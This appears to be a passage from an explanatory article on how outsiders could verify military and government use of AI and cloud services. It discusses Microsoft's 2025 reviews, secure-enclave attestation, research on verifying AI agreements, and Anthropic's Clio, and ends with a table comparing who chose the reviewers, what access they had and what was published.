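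The rules leave out ordinary cloud storage, presumably because Turner wanted them narrow enough for Google to accept. Much of what Microsoft found in 2025 would probably have fallen outside the rules, since storing phone calls involves no AI. They might have covered the ministry's use of AI services to process the calls.

Google didn't adopt the proposal, and no other company has tried it, so there is no evidence of how it works in practice.

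### Checking use without reading the secrets

Researchers are also working on ways for an auditor to check a computer's work without seeing the data. One approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The chip produces a signed record of which program ran inside. An auditor could use that record to confirm that an agreed classifier had checked the requests sent to that machine and produced the published number of flags, without reading the requests.

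Schnabl and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that runs safety tests on a Llama model this way, so that the model's owner and the auditor needn't trust each other. They did not test a customer's use of a model, which is harder to check. An army could do its forbidden work on a different machine, and the signed record would prove only that the classifier ran, not that its definition of surveillance was good.

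In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a larger version of the problem, how countries could check one another's compliance with AI rules. They examined security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. They concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance, but that many of the tools have not yet been built or stress-tested.

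Companies could already use a simpler method, which is to publish statistics on how the military uses their models. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that groups conversations with Claude by subject and shows its staff only summaries of groups above a minimum size. A developer that hosted a military deployment could use a similar system to report, for example, what share of requests concerned identifying individuals. This wouldn't work on networks like the one where the military used Claude, because Anthropic received no conversations from that network.

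### Questions to ask of any review

| | Microsoft, May 2025 | Microsoft, August 2025 to June 2026 | OpenAI's own verification | Turner's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the reviewer? | Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI checks its own deployment | The company, though both sides must accept the auditor |
| What access did the reviewer have? | Employees and documents | Business records, but no customer files | Requests and answers, by OpenAI's account | Full contracts, with classified details for cleared members only |
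| What did the company publish? | A blog post | Its own statements and summary, but not the law firm's report | An assurance without figures | Yearly counts, for AI staff only |
| Who can repeat the check? | Nobody outside | Nobody outside | Nobody outside | A second cleared reviewer, if the body asks for one |

Journalists came closest to repeating Microsoft's first review, working without the company's permission from leaked documents and sources in Israeli intelligence. If no one inside a customer's organization will talk to outsiders, a mistaken review may never be corrected.

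Outsiders can also check what question the company gave the reviewer. The May statement was mostly about whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, which is nearly impossible to establish from emails and interviews. In August, after the Guardian's allegation, the reviewers had a narrower question about one unit storing phone calls in Europe, and Microsoft's own accounts could help answer it.
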